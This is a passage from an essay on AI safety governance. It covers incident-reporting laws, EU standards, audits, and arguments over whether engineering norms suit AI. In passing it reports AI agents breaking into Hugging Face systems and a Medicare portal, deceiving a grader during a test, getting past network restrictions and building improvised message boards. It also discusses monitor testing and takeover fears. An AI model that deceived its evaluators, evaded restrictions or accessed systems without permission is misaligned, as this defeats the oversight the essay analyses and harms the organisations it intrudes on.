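A developer can follow every rule of investigation and still start far too late. In a second case, AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The developer learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September. In the earlier case, Hugging Face noticed the intruders itself, and OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day the evidence pointed to OpenAI's own agents. Better monitoring would shorten the time to discovery in a case like Medicare's, but a legal deadline can shorten only the time between discovery and disclosure.

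California has had such a deadline since January 2026. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face agents tried to deceive a grader during a test of something else, so it is debatable whether this category applies.

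New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. In the European Union, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for these reports, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. These duties apply to models on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but the research model that did most of the damage was not, so it is less clear whether the duties cover it.

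All these reporting periods start when the developer learns of the incident, so the two months before anyone noticed the Medicare access would not count. The developer reports to the authorities in California, New York or Brussels. These AI laws do not give the victim a general right to hear from the developer, although data-protection or contract law may. None of the three laws creates an investigator with the NTSB's independence and access.

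### An institute like the nuclear operators'

One proposal is for AI developers to create an industry body modelled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear operators founded INPO in 1979, months after Three Mile Island, because they expected the public to hold all of them responsible for the next accident. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years. The chief executives hear the ratings at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer charges more to cover plants with poor ratings. INPO also collects reports of faults and near misses and passes the lessons on to every operator.

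AI developers could use that last service now. Wijk and colleagues mention that improvised message boards have also turned up in incidents with other companies' agents. A developer that had heard about one in May could have searched its own systems for others, even if nobody could explain why agents build them. Engineers who inspect a rival's test environment may also spot things that the rival's own staff no longer notice.

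The rest of INPO's arrangement would be harder for AI developers to copy. American electricity companies mostly had local monopolies when they set INPO up, so they lost little by showing one another how they worked. AI developers compete directly and treat their training methods as secrets. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages operators to be frank but prevents outsiders from using the reports to judge whether a plant is safe. An AI institute that kept its reports confidential would not have told the public much about the Hugging Face break-in.

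INPO is also backed by a regulator that can shut plants down. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board again, and the company's senior managers left. No American agency has comparable power to stop a frontier developer's training, so a developer that ignored an AI institute's criticism would mainly risk its reputation with its competitors.

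## Europe's delayed AI standards and the objection that norms are premature

Anyone who inspects AI developers, whether for an industry institute or a regulator, needs written requirements to check them against. The European Union requested such requirements in May 2023, and the first took legal effect in October 2026. Those who think engineering norms are premature for AI could cite this delay as evidence.

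### How a standard fills in the law

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems, who are usually the companies that place them on the market. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants or marking exams. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The duties are general. For example, a provider has to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but a company that sells a program for ranking applicants can't tell from that word how many good candidates the program may wrongly reject.

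Technical standards are supposed to fill this gap. CEN and CENELEC, which bring together the standards organisations of 34 countries, write them at the European Commission's request. A joint committee drafts the text, the national members comment on it in a public enquiry, and they normally vote on the result. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law and, if so, proposes citing it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on it is a harmonised standard, and regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching parts of the Act. The standard is voluntary, but a provider who doesn't use it must show compliance another way.

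The presumption can also determine who checks a system. If a system is high-risk because of its use, the provider can usually assess it without outside help. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can do so only if they have applied harmonised standards.

### Two missed deadlines

The Commission's request covered ten subjects: risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and the assessment of whether a system complies. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the Commission extended the deadline to August 2025 and that the two bodies missed that one too.

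The standards were delayed partly because they require consensus among many interested parties, as the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, points out. The Commission had also requested them more than a year before the final text of the Act came out. The committee also had to address harm to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, which product standards had rarely covered.

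In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next edition. A small group would also finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that these changes could damage consensus and have serious unintended consequences. For example, a national body might find a fault during the enquiry, and providers could still rely on the faulty text until the next edition.

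The EU then postponed the high-risk duties themselves in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, 16 months later than planned. They start on 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products, a year later than planned. The legislators explain in the recitals that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

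TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, as saying when the delay was proposed that it was "not about backing down from the rules". It also mentions reports that large American and European technology firms had lobbied for looser rules. Both accounts may be true. But the missing standards did not strictly require a delay, because they are voluntary and regulators could have enforced the general duties without them. Doing so would have left providers less certain of what to do but protected job applicants 16 months sooner.

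The only harmonised standard so far is EN 18286, on quality management. National members had 12 weeks to vote and comment on the draft, and 17 outside organisations, including trade union and equality bodies, could also comment, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the newsletter adamleonsmith. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard took legal effect. The Commission requested the standard about two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and it took effect about six weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

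The other standards are still in development. The Commission has not requested any for general-purpose models such as these two. It recommends a voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

### What the risk management draft fixes

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft that went out for enquiry in May, gives a good idea of what these standards will contain. A provider would have to write down what the system is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, then look for hazards and estimate how likely and severe each harm is. It would compare these risks with its own criteria for what is acceptable, reduce any that don't meet them, and judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable taken together. After launch, it would keep collecting information and revise its conclusions.

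The draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose two companies sell programs that rank job applicants. One company allows its program to wrongly reject one suitable applicant in 50, tests it on 150 suitable applicants, and finds no wrongful rejections. The other sets its limit at one in 1,000, tests 3,000 suitable applicants, and also finds none. By the 3/*n* rule, each company has supported its claim, and each might satisfy the draft, although the first company's limit allows 20 times the error rate of the second's.

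The companies would have to take account of the state of the art when setting limits, so a limit of one in 50 would be hard to defend if competitors routinely managed one in 1,000. But the draft gives no figures to start from, whereas Congress gave the boiler inspectors of 1852 a figure of 110 psi.

Mature fields can have process standards too. The international standard for medical devices, on which the draft draws, also leaves the acceptable level of risk to the manufacturer. But makers of medical devices also have standards that set numerical limits, such as a tenth of a milliampere for the current that most equipment may leak into a patient in normal use. Similar limits may eventually be set for narrow AI products, such as programs that read X-rays. For general-purpose models, nobody has proposed a credible list of quantities to limit, let alone the limits.

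### American audits without a standard

Europe has tried to write standards first, and will then let many providers check their own compliance. In the United States, several measures rely on auditors although there is no technical standard to audit against. Illinois's SB 315 relies on outside audits of frontier developers. California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. At the White House on 29 September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord that includes internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

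Such an auditor could still check a lot. Suppose a developer has promised to test each model for cyber abilities before release, keep monitoring logs for a year, and have three managers approve each launch. The auditor can compare the test and release dates, ask for last October's logs, and look for the three signatures. She can also repeat some of the tests and plant examples of misbehaviour to see how many the monitors catch. These checks don't require a theory of the model, and some would have been useful at OpenAI in June 2026, when staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

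She can't tell from any of this whether the cyber test was hard enough or the pass mark high enough. An accountant can certify a company's profits because accounting standards define profit. If every company wrote its own definition, the accountant could confirm only that each company had followed the one it wrote. An audit against a developer's own promises is also easier to pass if the developer promises little.

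Who pays the auditor also matters. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. The boiler inspectors of 1838 were in a similar position because boat owners paid their fees, and an AI auditor that depended on a few very large clients would be too. A public register makes bad auditors easier to identify but doesn't change who pays them.

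Audits might still help to produce standards. An auditor who visits several developers will learn which precautions are common and which fail, much as boiler insurers did in the nineteenth century. Those lessons can contribute to standards only if auditors are able to share them.

### The case against early norms

Several of these difficulties appear in the general objection that engineering norms are premature for AI. The five main arguments for this objection come from people who don't necessarily agree with one another.

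Mao and Hong argue that nobody can specify in advance what a general model should output, so there is nothing to test it against. The European draft gives this argument some support, since it specifies a process and lets the provider set the levels.

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that even good tests would not tell us how a neural network will behave in use. He imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin, and that gets 120 test multiplications right. We trust a pocket calculator after fewer tests because they confirm a simple theory of how it works, and that theory covers every pair of numbers. With the table, Worden thinks, we have learned only that 120 entries are correct. A neural network is like the table because the only full account of it is a list of billions of weights, and the only way to find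 out what they do with a new input is to run the network.

Worden's conclusion is too strong. If the tester picks the 120 entries at random, the 3/*n* rule lets him be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2.5 per cent of the entries are wrong, wherever the table came from. Someone who multiplies random numbers can rely on that. But in a table of a million entries, that still allows nearly 25,000 errors, and an attacker will look for them. The objection is therefore weak for a robotaxi on ordinary streets but strong for a chatbot under attack. Worden himself accepts something like this, since he allows that a neural network in a taxi may be safe if the taxi is expected to be safer than human drivers and nobody can sabotage it.

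He also argues that a manageable theory of a large network is impossible because it would have to include all the weights, but this doesn't follow. Physicists predict the pressure of a litre of air without listing its molecules, which far outnumber the weights in any network. Simon and colleagues hope for similar theories of networks, although these would mostly describe average behaviour.

The pace of change is a further problem, and Navaie mentions it as a reason not to copy aviation's targets. On the European timetable, numerical limits written for the models of 2023 would have been several generations out of date by the time they took effect.

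Long argues that it is hard to draw a boundary around a general-purpose agent when its user decides what it will do and what it can access.

Finally, an early rule can itself do harm, as Leveson warned when regulators accepted N-version programming. A certificate may also persuade people to trust a product that nobody has measured. For example, EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management, but a customer could easily mistake a certificate for a finding that the AI system is accurate.

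### "The Alignment Trap"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) strengthens the objection by claiming that it is impossible to teach a model to be safe. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a task. Yao argues that teaching a model to be safe would require examples that cover every rule, and that developers could produce these only if they could write the rules down. The paper adds five sets of mathematical arguments and concludes that AI development is "a wholesale abandonment of every single principle of safety".

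The opening argument is mistaken because people can recognise when a rule has been broken without being able to write the rule. Nobody can define a runway in pixels, but a pilot can look at a photograph and see that the detector has marked a taxiway as a runway. A developer can use such judgements to train and test a system without having the complete rule.

The mathematics also has serious faults. Yao claims to prove that the safe settings of a network's weights have "measure zero", which means that randomly chosen weights would have no chance of being safe. In the proof, each setting has a safety margin that changes continuously with the weights, and a setting is safe if its margin is at least ε. But suppose a setting's margin is 0.2, ε is 0.1, and the margin changes by at most 5 for each unit that the weights move. Then every setting within a distance of 0.02 is also safe. These settings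 fill a small ball, which does not have measure zero. Yao's own experiment also counts against the claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) met the paper's safety threshold, whereas a set of measure zero should have produced none.

Another theorem is that checking a policy's safety is "coNP-complete", which means roughly that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Yao builds a policy that takes *m* yes-or-no values as input and is unsafe whenever a certain logical formula is false. Checking that the policy is perfectly safe then means checking that the formula is true for all 2^*m* inputs. The proof works only if the tolerated error rate is below 2^−*m*, the rate that a single bad input would cause. A tolerance of 10⁻⁹ meets this condition only if *m* is 29 or less, since 2⁻³⁰ is below 10⁻⁹, though Yao suggests that it does so for any sufficiently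 complex system. With 29 values there are about 537 million inputs, and a computer that checks 1,000 a second could try them all in six days. With more values the proof no longer applies to a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, and a developer could instead test about three billion random inputs, which would take 35 days at the same speed.

Such a test would help only if real inputs resembled random ones and the computer could recognise a failure, so it doesn't solve the practical problem of unrepresentative tests and uncounted failures. But that problem is familiar, and no theorem shows that it is insoluble. A problem that is hard in the worst case may also be manageable for a particular design. No general method can check every possible program for errors, yet engineers certify aircraft software, partly because they write it in a way that makes it easy to check.

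Yao also lists four principles of safety engineering that AI is supposed to violate, and the descriptions are stricter than the practice:

- Engineers must list every credible hazard. They do try, but reactor engineers underrated some important ones, and the European draft asks only for misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable".
- They must have a complete specification. In practice many specifications only set limits.
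- They must test across the whole operating domain. Here Yao is right about general-purpose models, which have no stated domain to cover.
- They must build predictable systems. Yao says that AI's failure modes "actively shift during operation", but a model with frozen weights doesn't change unless someone retrains it, though its surroundings may.

The F-16 fighter is a counterexample to Yao's illustration of the last principle, that aerospace engineers do not deploy unstable airframes. It is deliberately unstable at low speeds, which makes it more agile, and a computer continually corrects it to keep it in the air. The designers showed that the aircraft and the computer were stable together. They could do this because they understood the aerodynamics well, so the example still partly supports Yao's point.

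Yao calculates that a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions will fail every 11.6 days. So an error rate that sounds tiny can be far too high for software that runs continuously at that speed. But the calculation leaves out independent checks. If a check missed one failure in 10,000, a failure would get through only about once in 317 years.

### What developers can do without a theory

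The replies to the objection start with norms that don't require understanding the model. A developer can keep records, report incidents, let someone other than the project's managers stop a test, and give investigators access to the evidence. Leveson's analysis of accidents as failures of control requires little more than these practices. In Nguyen's terms, process rules demand operational rigour where epistemic rigour is missing. They also still apply when the model changes, so the Europeans had some reason to begin with quality management.

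A company can follow process rules and still make a dangerous product. A factory could earn a quality certificate for a useless product as long as it made every unit the same way. The RAF Nimrod that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case. Process norms are worth having because they make it more likely that somebody notices a fault and that others hear about it, but they don't establish that a model is safe.

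A more ambitious reply is that safety is a property of the whole system. Leveson has argued this for decades, and Roel Dobbe applied her approach to AI in a 2022 paper, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. Worden takes a similar position, although he is among the most pessimistic about neural networks. He thinks a safety argument has to cover both the network and an outer guardrail that can veto anything it does, so that safety no longer depends on what the network outputs. The conventional program that checks the runway detector is a guardrail of this kind.

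This reply depends on how much judgement the guardrail needs. Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy office supplies through an account limited to ten orders a day of at most £200 each. Even a malicious agent can waste no more than £2,000 a day, and the company can work that out without knowing anything about the agent's weights. If the agent can also send email, no simple limit is enough, because the harm depends on the content of the message and who believes it, so the guardrail has to judge that content. A second neural network could provide some of that judgement, but the safety argument would then rest on another component that nobody fully understands.

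The spending limit also illustrates engineers' traditional response to ignorance, which is to leave a wider margin, as they do with soil, or to use the thing less ambitiously. If they know too little to choose a margin, they can keep people away. On this view, the argument that nobody understands general-purpose models is a reason for stricter limits on their use, not for having none. Developers would answer, correctly, that such limits remove much of a model's value, but a boiler limit in 1830 would also have removed much of a boiler's value.

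Early rules can still lock in a bad method, and the replies to this objection are only partly convincing. Regulators can reduce the risk by requiring a result, as the boiler pressure test did, and by setting a date for revising each rule, but for the most capable models they often can't state the result they want. The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* reports the view that Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, gave in September 2026. She expects AI to need something like civil aviation's safety regime "in time to come", but thinks the practical work has to begin now, while the safeguards are still taking shape. Starting now seems right for testing methods and trained assessors, which take years to develop whatever the final rules are.

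### Stopping, or demanding proof

Two groups largely accept that the field is too immature for ordinary engineering norms, and conclude that it should face tighter restrictions. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also compare AI research to alchemy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a system far more capable than people to pursue goals that its makers never chose, and to kill everyone in the process. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. They don't think practice on weaker systems solves the problem, because a system that behaves well while weak may behave differently once it could overpower people. They want an international treaty to halt AI development, with monitoring of anyone who holds more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

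Their conclusion does not follow from the charge that AI development is a craft alone. Steamboat builders didn't understand boilers either, but banning steamboats would have been a poor answer, because an explosion killed only the people nearby and others could improve the design. The argument for stopping AI development also needs the claims that a failure could be irreversible and that smaller failures won't teach developers enough to avoid it. The Hugging Face break-in is mixed evidence for the second claim. OpenAI learned a good deal from it about its training and monitoring, but another agent got past the network restrictions in September.

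Stopping is also an ordinary engineering norm. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, and American regulators let it fly again 20 months later, once Boeing had corrected identified faults. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt before an accident happens, and nobody can yet list the repairs that would end that halt. If they are right about the stakes, halting is still the sensible course, but the treaty would be harder to negotiate because governments would be agreeing to a halt of unknown length.

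The guaranteed-safe AI programme would let developers continue with designs that permit proof. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set it out in a 2024 paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They call for a mathematical model of the world that the AI acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within that model. Some versions would require only a proven limit on the probability of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded a similar programme.

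A much simplified insulin pump shows how this works. Suppose a neural network recommends doses. The world model is that each unit of insulin lowers the patient's blood sugar by at most 2 millimoles per litre. The specification is that blood sugar must not fall below 4. If *g* is the current reading, a small conventional program can enforce

dose ≤ (*g* − 4)/2

With a reading of 9, it allows at most 2.5 units, which lowers the level by no more than 5. The proof takes one line and holds whatever the network recommends.

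But the proof holds only if the world model is accurate. Exercise can make the body more sensitive to insulin. If each unit lowers blood sugar by 3 instead of 2, the same 2.5 units take the patient from 9 to 1.5, which could kill him. The error is in the assumption about the patient, not in the verification. An engineer can measure that sensitivity, watch for changes and leave a margin, so the method looks promising for pumps, power grids and other systems whose physics people understand well.

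It looks much harder for general-purpose models. Worden, who also wants to control AI with world models, argues that such a model has to cover human society as well as the physical world, because much of the harm AI can do passes through people. He also wants engineers to build it with conventional software or explicit symbols, so they can prove things about it. For a system that answers any question from anyone, the world model would have to predict what people will do with the answers, and nobody knows how to write a model that can do that.
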